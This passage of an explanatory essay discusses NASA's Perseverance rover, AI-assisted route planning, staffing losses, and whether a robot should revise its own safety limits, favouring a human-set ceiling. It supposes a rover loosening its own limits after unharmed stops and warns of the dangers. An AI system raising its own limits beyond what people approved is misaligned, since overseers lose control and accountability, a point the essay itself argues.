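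According to Anthropic, the engineers estimate that the method will halve the time needed to plan a route. This is a forecast, not a measured saving. *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars* (Buntz, 2026) gives the signal delay between the planets as the motivation, but a route planned by AI on Earth takes just as long to reach Mars as one planned by people. The method may instead reduce the time people spend on each plan.

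In August 2026, *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (Loupia, 2026) said NASA was still testing the tool and named only the two December drives. There may have been other drives, but this suggests that the method had not become routine.

### Should a robot revise its own limits?

One argument for giving robots more authority is that people take much longer to change a limit than the minutes a signal takes to reach Mars. Almost three years passed between the arm's first false stop and the limits designed for its folded pose. The group that reviewed AutoNav first met in April 2024, and the resulting software reached the rover 16 months later. A rover can also measure its own tilt, temperature and slip immediately, while engineers have to wait for the data.

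Staffing is another reason, because a short-staffed team has less time to find out which limits are too tight. In the period that Maimone and colleagues cover, 25 people left the robotic operations team, which reduced its size by 53.2 percent, and the mission could replace only 40 percent of them because of budget cuts. In January 2025, wildfires near JPL halted operations for twelve days and displaced many of the staff. Their colleagues took on extra planning shifts, which slowed longer-term work.

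But adding autonomy takes staff time before it saves any. Engineers began developing the On Board Planner in 2016, seven years before it took control. A system that could change its own limits would be harder to test than one with fixed limits, because engineers would have to test its behaviour under every limit it might set.

The evidence for a looser limit also often comes from outside the robot. Perseverance could not learn how strong its arm is from the times the arm survived, because an arm that withstands 250 newtons may show no sign that it would break at 260. If a rover raised a limit by 10 percent after every stop that caused no visible harm, the limit would more than double after eight such stops. Faulty sensors would make this worse, because raising the limit after a false reading like the one on sol 521 would leave the sensor's error uncorrected.

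Accountability is another reason to leave these changes to people. When engineers change a limit, there is a record of who accepted which tests. Operators can also reconstruct the planner's decisions with a tool that reruns its software from the conditions recorded on Mars. A rover that revised its own limits could keep a similar log, but a person would still be accountable for allowing it to do so.

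Even fixed limits can be hard for operators to keep track of. Hazelrig and colleagues report that workarounds in the planner's heating software reduced some margins, occasionally below zero, without showing users. They also warn that failures of an autonomous system can shake experienced operators' confidence, because the causes are less obvious than a simple command error. Limits that changed during the sol would add to this problem.

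For a rover that can wait, the best compromise is probably to let it adjust a working limit under a ceiling that only people can raise. This would suit Perseverance's arm, because engineers already have a model that uses tilt and temperature to predict the force of unfolding it. The rover could use the model to set a limit each time, never above the structural limit. It would then tolerate a high load on a cold slope and still react early to an unexpected load on flat ground.

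A vehicle under an ice shelf may not have time to request permission to loosen a limit, so its owners have to give permission before it leaves. They might require it to stay at least 10 metres from the ice but allow 5 metres if that is the only way out before the battery runs low. The owners would choose the smaller distance based on tests of the vehicle's sonar and steering, and the vehicle would decide when the exception applies.
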